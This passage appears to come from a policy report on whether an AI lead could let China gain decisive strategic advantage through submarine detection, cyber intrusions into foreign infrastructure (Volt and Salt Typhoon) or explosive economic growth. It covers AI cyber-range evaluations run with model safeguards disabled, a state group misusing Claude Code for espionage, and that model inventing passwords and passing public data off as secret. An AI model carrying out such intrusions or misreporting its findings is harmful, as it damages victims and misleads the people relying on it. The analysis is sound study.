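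To use its advantage as a threat, China would also have to reveal enough about it to be believed. Pimpale thinks a country that saw it had no chance might give in without a fight. But once the Americans knew how China tracked their submarines, they could start developing countermeasures. If China kept the system secret, it could surprise them in a war but could not use it to win concessions beforehand.

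### If AI progress became very fast

The case for deterrence is weakest if AI improves so quickly that the other side has no time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast a country turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the rivals adapt more slowly, they are vulnerable for a time. This would be especially dangerous if China gained its advantage through software alone, for example by finding submarine tracks in data it had already collected, because the Americans might not notice the change, whereas they could hardly miss thousands of new satellites and interceptors.

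Pimpale estimates that preparing a disarming strike would take two to five years after a country gains a sufficient AI lead. The current American lead is six to nine months. A Chinese lead of the same length would end long before the preparations were complete, unless faster AI progress made those months much more valuable or the lead kept growing.

AI could design a satellite much faster than it could build and launch thousands of them. If AI instantly completed nine-tenths of a four-year programme, the remaining tenth would still take almost five months, however intelligent the AI became. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's Law. Very cheap and fast mass production would shorten that time, but China would still need to launch the satellites and learn from their failures.

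The United States would also be slow to replace its main deterrent. Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years, even with advanced AI. If China could threaten the existing submarines within two years, they might be vulnerable for three to five years before the new class was ready. But the United States could send more submarines to sea, change their routes and deploy decoys within weeks or months. It could also put more warheads on its existing missiles.

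Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff could "really change the calculus", and neither she nor Winter-Levy ruled it out. Winter-Levy expects political and institutional limits to outlast the technical ones, because leaders would need time to understand and trust a new capability. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would find a method of detecting submarines that no physicist has thought of. If it did, a Chinese lead would be far more dangerous than the same lead today. But the most convincing evidence that the method works would probably still come from testing it at sea, where American crews might notice that something was following them.

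### Preparing for the worst

A government that feared losing its deterrent would probably act long before it was certain of the loss. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires the missiles automatically unless someone regularly stops it. The Soviet Union built a less automatic system, Perimeter, to transfer launch authority if an attack killed its leaders. Such measures would make a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental war more likely.

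Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. If the United States feared a Chinese first strike, it might give officers in Petrov's position less time to judge a warning, or rely more on software.

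Arms control could reduce these dangers, for example by limiting interceptors or satellites. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Pimpale doubts that a country with a large lead would accept a treaty that eliminated that lead.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

The United States could also try to stop China from gaining or keeping an AI lead. Pimpale lists possible measures, including cutting off supplies, corrupting training data, sabotaging training runs and, at the extreme, attacking data centres or researchers. American restrictions on chip sales are already a mild form of cutting off supplies. Sabotage would have to come early, because destroying a data centre achieves little once copies of the trained model exist elsewhere.

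In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could keep the peace. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

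The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak partly because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while a government may not know that a rival is close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, especially if progress came from better algorithms rather than a huge new data centre. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

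The threat also requires a state to attack first to stop an AI project, whereas under mutual assured destruction a country retaliates after an enemy has struck it. The attack might not succeed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Chinese labs could repair their systems or continue at another site.

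Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the main dangers of a race. They think it especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. If China were about to take a decisive lead, it could promise to leave the United States alone, but nothing would force it to keep its word afterward, so Washington might prefer to fight while it still could. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike even by a superintelligence. But they warn that an unjustified fear of such a strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

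China's nuclear weapons would make an open American attack on its data centres extremely risky. China has about 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, although many may be empty. The United States would probably try cyberattacks and tighter chip controls first, and might stop there. Even if China's arsenal could not disarm the United States, it might therefore still protect the laboratories behind China's lead.

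## Cyber access to foreign critical infrastructure

Armies and fleets are less effective far from home, but distance does little to protect a power station or port whose computers are connected to the internet. If an AI lead made those computers much easier to break into, China might be able to threaten countries its military could not reach.

Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to power, water, transport or telephone systems in peacetime and keeping it to disrupt them in a crisis. Espionage can begin with the same kind of break-in, but its aim is to collect information. An intruder who is prepositioning may take almost nothing and wait for years. The two can look alike from outside, and a spy inside a telephone network might later shut it down. Governments therefore infer the purpose from which organisations the intruders target and what they do once inside.

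### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that American and allied agencies first described publicly in May 2023. The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and others in February 2024. The group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. In one case, it had reached a control system, which runs physical equipment, and could have moved on to a second.

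The American agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt services. It stole passwords, returned to steal newer ones, and otherwise kept its activity to a minimum. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower, but expected disruption in the United States to affect Canada too. *Chinese hackers targeting assets in Hawaii* (Boylan, 2023) reports that officials told The Washington Post the choice of targets suggested a plan to slow the movement of American troops and equipment in a war over Taiwan.

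Beijing denies involvement in the Volt Typhoon intrusions. In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that the group was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented its link to the Chinese state. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had made indirect remarks that the Americans present took as an admission and a warning about Taiwan.

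American officials have disagreed about how much access remains. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure* quotes Kristina Walter of the NSA as saying in July 2025 that the Volt Typhoon hackers had "really failed" to stay hidden. They had spent ten months of 2023 inside a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts before they were removed. But an article reposted by SoylentNews reports that the security company Dragos found a closely related group still breaking into American electricity, oil and gas companies during 2025. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), a senior American energy official says that there has been no large-scale breach of the grid, but that hackers have probably entered some infrastructure networks and are waiting.

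In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, described a covert network that Volt Typhoon had used for about three years to disguise its connections. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the researchers had notified hundreds of victims and saw a heavy focus on Hawaii, California and Texas. Their lead researcher cautioned that the victim count was incomplete.

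### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is mainly an espionage campaign. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), signed by agencies from 13 countries, dates the activity to at least 2021. The hackers entered telephone, government, transport, hotel and military networks, and the agencies concluded that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world. The FBI said the campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025).

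The hackers also stayed inside US National Guard networks for almost a year, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. In December 2025, investigators found a breach of email accounts used by staff of several US House committees. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected what he called "unfounded speculation and accusations" (Singh, 2026, *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign*).

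T-Mobile caught the intruders early, and in 2024 its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised machine to get them out, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). AT&T and Verizon say their networks are now secure, but Senator Maria Cantwell complains in Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) that neither would release the security reviews that might prove it.

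### What an AI lead could add

China achieved all this with little known help from AI, and ordinary software already lets hackers search for weaknesses on a huge scale. In CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, an FBI agent says one Chinese group's scanning tool ran more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024. AI could help more with the later stages, when hackers have to understand an unfamiliar network and decide what to try next.

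The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures models' cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese lead of six to nine months, the same as the current American lead, would let Chinese models complete tasks about two to four times as long as their rivals could. The estimate is rough, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and two later models did much better than the trend.

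AISI also builds simulated networks for models to attack. By May 2026 one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. These networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a simulation with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000.

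Real attacks would be harder. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one important protection did not work in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The models only had to gain control of some office-type computers. An attacker who wanted to cut off a city's electricity would also have to understand the local equipment and keep access until the right moment, perhaps for years.

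The best evidence from a real campaign concerns GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that the group was using Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

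If those shares held for prepositioning, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets, so a unit able to watch 200 foreign networks might watch 1,000 to 2,000. But GTG-1002 was stealing information, succeeded in only a few cases and did not have to stay hidden for years. Claude also invented some passwords and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its work. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence, estimated the shares itself.

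The group was also using an American company's model, so Anthropic could study its activity and ban its accounts. If China had the best models, its hackers could run them on Chinese computers, where no foreign company could see them or cut them off. The hackers would still need chips to run the models. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, found that each tenfold increase in the compute used for an attack improved results by about the same amount. China's shortage of compute might therefore barely weaken a single important attack, but it would limit how many attacks China could run at once.

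### How defenders gain from the same tools

A utility can use the same AI to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. It has its network plans and can test its systems openly, while an intruder must work quietly from outside. When a software company fixes a flaw, all its customers can install the fix. AISI tested several advanced models on a copy of its cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. But one basic commercial alarm system detected none of the models' activity, so owners may need better monitoring as well as better software.

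Attackers still need only one way in, and defenders are often slow to fix weaknesses. Many power and water companies run old equipment that they can't easily update or shut down. The energy official who spoke to McDonnell was especially worried about rural utilities that supply military bases and may have one person doing all the IT work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A small utility would struggle to do that without outside help.

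If China led in AI, its models might find software flaws that American ones missed. To keep that advantage, China would have to avoid selling or publishing the models, because defenders abroad could use them to find the same flaws. It would therefore have to choose between keeping its full advantage in hacking and spreading its best AI abroad.

### Why hidden access makes a poor threat

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, from "compellence", which makes an opponent do something. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give in publicly. To compel the United States to stop arming Taiwan, for example, China would have to convince American leaders that it could cause serious harm, that it would do so if they refused, and that it would stop if they agreed.

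China's denials that it has access to foreign infrastructure help it avoid punishment, but they also make it difficult to use that access as a threat. A government that says it has no access to a power grid can hardly threaten to switch the grid off. It could hint, as Chinese officials may have done in Geneva, but the other side might misunderstand the hint or decide that China was bluffing.

China could prove its access by naming the utilities it had entered, but their engineers would then search for the intruders, shut them out and warn everyone with similar equipment. A brief blackout in one town would be more convincing, but it would start the same search. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) makes this point and contrasts cyberattacks with conventional weapons, which a state can display without losing them.

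Keeping access to more networks also makes an accidental discovery more likely. Suppose each hidden intrusion has a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery every month. China would have an 89 per cent chance of keeping all of ten intrusions hidden for a year, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance with 500. One discovery could expose many of the other intrusions if China had used the same methods everywhere. AI might reduce that risk by varying the methods.

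The strongest reason to think that AI could keep the threat credible is that hackers can regain access after being removed. Volt Typhoon was already building a new covert network before the FBI took down an older one in December 2023, and used it more heavily afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). If AI let China regain access faster than defenders removed it, China would not have to protect any one intrusion and could tell a government that expelling its hackers was pointless.

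The share of time China had access to a typical network would then depend on how long each intrusion lasted and how long China took to break in again. The figures in the table are invented, except that the intrusion in the first row lasts about as long as the one in Massachusetts.

| Days before defenders remove the intruders | Days before the intruders return | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
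| 300 | 60 | 83% |
| 30 | 60 | 33% |
| 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 3 | 7 | 30% |

Attackers can offset even large improvements in defence by working faster, and defenders can respond by speeding up too. A large Chinese lead in AI might keep the world close to the conditions in the third row for a while. Even then, China could not be sure which networks it would have access to on the day it needed them.

### Retaliation, and what disruption can achieve

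Governments often tolerate espionage. The US Treasury planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon in December 2025 but dropped them to protect the trade truce with China, according to Singh. A blackout that killed hospital patients could provoke a much stronger response, in which the United States attacked Chinese infrastructure, seized Chinese assets or used military force. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure. American leaders might not go that far, but China could not rule out a nuclear response unless it had also disabled US nuclear forces or their command network.

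Disruption would be most useful as part of a war that China had already decided to fight. Power failures at ports, railways and fuel depots in Hawaii or California could delay American reinforcements, and a week's delay might matter early in an invasion of Taiwan. But American submarines and aircraft already in the region could keep fighting. In the wargames that delayed American entry, the PLA did better but still failed to take Taipei.

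Utilities can also restore service. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and staff turned it back on by hand within several hours. An attack that destroyed large transformers would be far worse, because replacements can take years to arrive. AI might also let China hit hundreds of utilities at once, so that they couldn't lend each other repair crews as they normally do. Such an attack could cause great suffering for weeks or months, but that does not reliably make a country surrender. Since 2022 Russia has destroyed much of Ukraine's generating capacity with missiles and drones, and Ukraine has kept fighting.

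### Using access more than once, and in more than one region

China's reach in cyberspace is already worldwide. In October 2026 American and partner agencies accused a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, of supporting intrusions that investigators had seen in Africa, North America and Southeast Asia, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. Few governments in Africa or Southeast Asia could remove skilled intruders alone, and fewer could retaliate. China might cause small failures that nobody could firmly trace, and so win concessions from these governments on a port contract or a United Nations vote. But they could ask others for help. US Cyber Command has sent teams to many partner countries, at those countries' invitation, to search for intruders.

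Espionage would probably give China more lasting power than sabotage. If China could read a foreign government's messages, it could learn the lowest offer that government would accept in each negotiation, without making a threat or revealing its access. AI could help China translate and sort far more stolen messages than its analysts could read. This intelligence would give China valuable leverage in every region, but knowing American leaders' plans would not let it control their decisions.

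A major attack would be harder to repeat, because a rich country would respond by replacing equipment, disconnecting some systems and training staff to run others by hand. China might find new ways in, especially if its AI stayed well ahead, but each attack would give the victim more reason to spend heavily on defence and to stop buying Chinese technology. Even a government that gave in the first time could make its grid harder to attack in the months before China made another demand.

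## Economic growth fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world

Economic growth gives rivals less reason to fight back than an attack on their power grids would, at least at first. If AI let one country produce nearly everything the world makes, that country might, without attacking anyone, become too strong for others to resist.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a British institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He calls his conclusions tentative and writes mostly about the United States, but the argument applies to any country that leads in AI. He thinks a country that outgrew the rest could gain a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

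### How growth could speed up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. A country can use its output to buy more machines, but it cannot quickly add workers, because people take about two decades to raise and train.

AI that could do mental and physical work would remove that limit. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do the work of extra people and produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. Some of the AI workers would do research that makes the next machines better. The growth rate would then keep rising, a pattern called superexponential growth.

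Davidson illustrates this with an equation for a country's output, Y, after t years:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is the country's starting output, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the country's growth rate equals k times its output, so a larger economy grows faster. If k is 0.03 and China starts with an output of 1 and a rival with 0.7, China at first grows by 3 per cent a year and the rival by 2.1 per cent.

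| Year | China's output | Rival's output | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 62% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 30 | 10 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 33 | 100 | 2.3 | 98% |

Both countries follow the same growth curve, but the rival stays about 14 years behind. China's share rises because a 14-year lead produces a much larger gap in output when growth is fast. If output doubled every two years, a country 14 years ahead would be seven doublings ahead, and its economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's.

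A lead of a few months would give a much smaller advantage. Davidson expects the stock of machines and buildings to double in about a year just after AGI arrives. If two countries had equally large economies and one began growing at that pace seven months before the other, its economy would become only about 50 per cent larger than the other's. A seven-month lead would make it 128 times as large only if output doubled every month.

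The equation cannot hold for long. In the example, China's output becomes infinite after 33 years and four months, and in year 33 it already doubles in two months. Factories take time to build, and robots cannot multiply faster than people or other robots can mine, process and ship their materials. Land and energy also run short eventually. Davidson thinks output might double in weeks with the best possible technology, but he too expects growth to stop eventually. The rival could then catch up. If China's output stopped growing at 10 in year 30, the rival would match it in year 44.

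### Why the leader needs half of world output

The equation leaves out trade between countries. Because countries trade, Davidson thinks the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. If a country with a quarter of world output cut itself off, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the others even if it stopped trading with them, so it could refuse any deal that threatened its lead.

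China produces about a fifth of world output after adjusting for price differences, and about 17 per cent at market exchange rates. Davidson suggests that AI could raise China's share above half, and compares this to how industrialisation raised Britain's share. He notes that Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. China now produces about a quarter as much as all other countries combined. If that ratio also grew eightfold, China would produce two-thirds of world output.

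Britain is a weak precedent because its rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half of world output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated its share at about 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, so it roughly tripled in a period that included the Industrial Revolution. If China's output tripled relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 20 to about 43 per cent. The seven-month lead in the earlier example would raise it only to about 27 per cent.

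A country that restricted trade would also have to replace its imports. Making advanced chips, for instance, requires machines and materials from several countries. Davidson imagines that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept this because it would recover quickly, in about 19 months if its output doubled every year. He considers a gradual withdrawal from trade more plausible.

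However, his equation implies that a smaller economy also grows more slowly. With the numbers used above, an economy that shrank from 10 to 3.3 would take almost seven years to recover, while one that shrank from 1 to 0.33 would take 67 years. China would therefore do better to wait until its growth was very fast before cutting off trade. But the longer it waited, the more time its trading partners would have to learn its technology.

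A bloc could reach half of world output more easily than China could alone, but its members might not trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal economies joined together and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that fear of this would always stop a bloc from forming. A shared ideology might hold the members together, AI might help them make binding promises, or they might accept the risk. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop its regions from breaking away. China's partners would have more reason to worry than members of a bloc of equals, since China would be much larger than any of them and could probably manage without them sooner.

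### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection about technological diffusion, the spread of technology from its inventor to others. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which helped Japan, South Korea and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks that graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign companies can also use distillation to learn from any AI they can buy access to, and can take apart any robot they buy.

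The leading country's companies would spread its technology for profit. AI could supply plans and designs, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be in other countries. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, so much of the new industry develops outside the United States. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

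Each sale would make the leading country richer but reduce its share of future world output. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many profitable sales, and every company would have a reason to evade the ban.

Copying might still be too slow to matter. If Chinese research ran 100 times faster, a rival that needed six months to copy a Chinese product would be behind by what used to be 50 years of progress. China might also replace most of its researchers with AI, leaving fewer people for foreign spies to recruit. But this assumes that the rival has no comparable AI. If its systems were only slightly weaker, they would speed up copying too, and the rival would have a working product to study. Copying would fail to limit China's lead mainly if Chinese AI were far better than anyone else's, or if China kept its best systems at home while growth was very fast.

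Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks a bloc led by the United States is most likely to succeed, because the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output and already restrict China's access to AI chips. He says a Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead in AI.

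### China's factories, robots and power stations

China's position is stronger in manufacturing than in total output. It does close to 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing, compared with about 17 per cent for the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, and had over two million in use. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity far faster.

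China's manufacturing base would matter most if AI software became cheap and widespread, and growth depended on how fast a country could build robots, power lines and factories. Davidson thinks China is more likely to exceed half of world output if superintelligence requires a huge industrial expansion. A Chinese company that designed a better robot could find most of the parts, and factories able to build it, within a few hours' drive.

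But China would also need chips to run millions of AI workers, and its labs have far less compute than American ones. American companies have invested more too. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a government economic report, puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Chinese state spending, estimated at $56 billion in 2025, makes up part of the difference. The chapter promotes the Trump administration's AI policy, but other measures of compute and investment also put the United States ahead.

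China's reliance on foreign customers is another weakness. Its households consume only about 40 per cent of what the country produces, much less than in most large economies, and its trade surplus in goods passed $1 trillion in 2025. Factory prices fell for three years from late 2022, partly because Chinese companies were making more than they could sell at a profit. If AI doubled China's industrial output, China would need to sell many of the extra goods abroad.

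In principle, the feedback loop in Davidson's argument needs no foreign customers. Beijing could order state banks and companies to put the extra output into more robots and power stations, which would produce still more of both. Chinese governments have directed investment on a huge scale before, but many of those projects earned poor returns. China also still has to import most of its oil and iron ore, which it pays for by exporting.

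### Could a party-state keep its technology to itself?

A government that controls its companies might stop diffusion more easily than a democracy. Davidson expects many Americans to object to cutting off friendly democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves. He thinks the United States might do so anyway if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. The Chinese Communist Party already has much of that control without a coup. It can block a foreign sale or stop an engineer from travelling, and no opposition party or independent court will overrule it. In July 2025, China began to require licences to export some of the technology used to make battery cathodes, an industry it dominates.

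China's record also shows how hard full control would be. The carmaker BYD and the battery company CATL have built or planned factories in Europe, where local staff can learn their methods. Provincial governments compete to support their own companies, which want foreign sales because competition at home is fierce. Beijing would also have to stop Chinese AI labs from publishing their best models, which would somewhat reduce China's reach abroad.

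Secrecy could also slow growth inside China. If Jeffrey Ding is right that a country rises by spreading a technology widely through its own economy, thousands of ordinary Chinese companies would need access to the best AI, and the more people used it, the harder it would be to keep secret. China could probably guard a few important technologies better than the United States could, but it would find it much harder to hide an industrial revolution from the countries that buy its products.

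### Resources in space

Davidson adds that a country could seize resources that nobody controls, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country with enough solar panels and factories elsewhere in the solar system could dwarf every economy on Earth.

Taking resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, a country that had grown to 90 per cent of world output would eventually run out of better technology to invent, and other countries would catch up. But they could not catch up if it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. It is less clear whether a country could use space to gain such a lead. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to take only 60 per cent of the new resources, unless the first to arrive could shut everyone else out.

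China has its own space station and plans to land people on the Moon by 2030, but the American company SpaceX launches far more mass into orbit than all of China's rockets. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, although it does not settle who owns the materials they extract. Rivals that saw China taking most of the solar system would have a strong reason to race China there.

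### Why most economists expect slower growth

Writers on this subject usually define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. The table shows how long China would need to raise its share of world output from 20 to 50 per cent if the rest of the world grew by 2 per cent a year.

| China's annual growth | Years to reach half of world output |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 95 |
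| 10% | 18 |
| 30% | 6 |

Outgrowing the world within a few years would therefore require near-explosive growth in China and little acceleration elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They calculate that growth could exceed 30 per cent a year, even without better technology, if an AI system that did one person's work cost $15,000 and the economy saved at least 20 per cent of its income. China saves more than 40 per cent, and at a rate of 40 per cent, their formula gives the same growth with a system that costs about $40,000. But they calibrated the formula for the American economy, and their estimate of the system's cost assumes that AI could do a person's work with about as much computation as the human brain uses, an amount that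 is highly uncertain.

An earlier review by Trammell and Korinek likewise found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth, even if people still did the research. The main disagreement is over what happens when AI can do most but not all tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the remaining tasks would act as "weak links". A car factory with unlimited engines still cannot sell more cars than it has brakes for. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Total output would then be multiplied by

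(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti favour a value of 0.3. If AI took over all the cognitive work that accounts for a third of American output, total output would then rise by just under a fifth. If it took over 95 per cent of the economy, output would rise to about 3.6 times its previous level, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5 per cent.

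The result depends heavily on σ. Automating the same third of the economy would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. They estimate that American growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both estimates extrapolate from past rates of automation, so they would be too low if AI learned to do most jobs within a few years.

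Economists surveyed about AI also expect modest growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), they predicted that annual American growth would be only 3.5 per cent by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They put the chance of AI advancing that fast at 14 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

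Karger and colleagues cite an even lower estimate, a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. The White House chapter lists forecasts of gains ranging from about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. It argues that the AI investment boom, which added 1.3 per cent to American output at an annual rate in early 2025, already seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. But this spending by companies does not yet show that AI has made the economy more productive. Nearly all the forecasts assume that AI will replace only part of human work.

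Research could have bottlenecks too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hired, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. If China had a million AI researchers, a million more might mostly duplicate their work. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, though perhaps later than standard models predict. Benjamin Jones (2025) also finds that bottlenecks are one of the main limits on how far AI can speed up research, along with the share of tasks it does and how well it does them.

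*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The simulation shows that explosive growth may not require full automation of the economy, but it does not show that companies could build mines and power stations as fast as the model requires.

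Physical construction may slow China less than other countries, because it builds railways and power stations unusually fast. The effect of regulation is harder to predict. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth only if governments everywhere maintained it for a long time. If democracies restricted AI and China did not, China would gain ground. But the Communist Party fears unrest, so it might also slow automation if tens of millions of people lost their jobs.

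Demand could also limit growth. As manufactured goods became almost free, people would spend more of their income on whatever remained scarce, such as land or care from another person. An economy could then make 100 times as many goods while the total value of its output grew much less.

### Whether rivals would stand by

Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his essay. Unless growth became explosive almost overnight, other governments would have years to notice China pulling away. They have already reacted to much smaller changes. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent, and the European Union added duties of up to 35 per cent.

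Weak links would also give rivals a way to resist. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damaging one link can do great harm when everything else depends on it. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system, but a government could exploit the same weakness by refusing to sell an essential input. Even a small country like the Netherlands could do this by withholding its chipmaking machines. China would have to replace every such input before it could safely ignore its suppliers. If other governments believed China was about to do that, they might consider sabotage or even a preventive attack.

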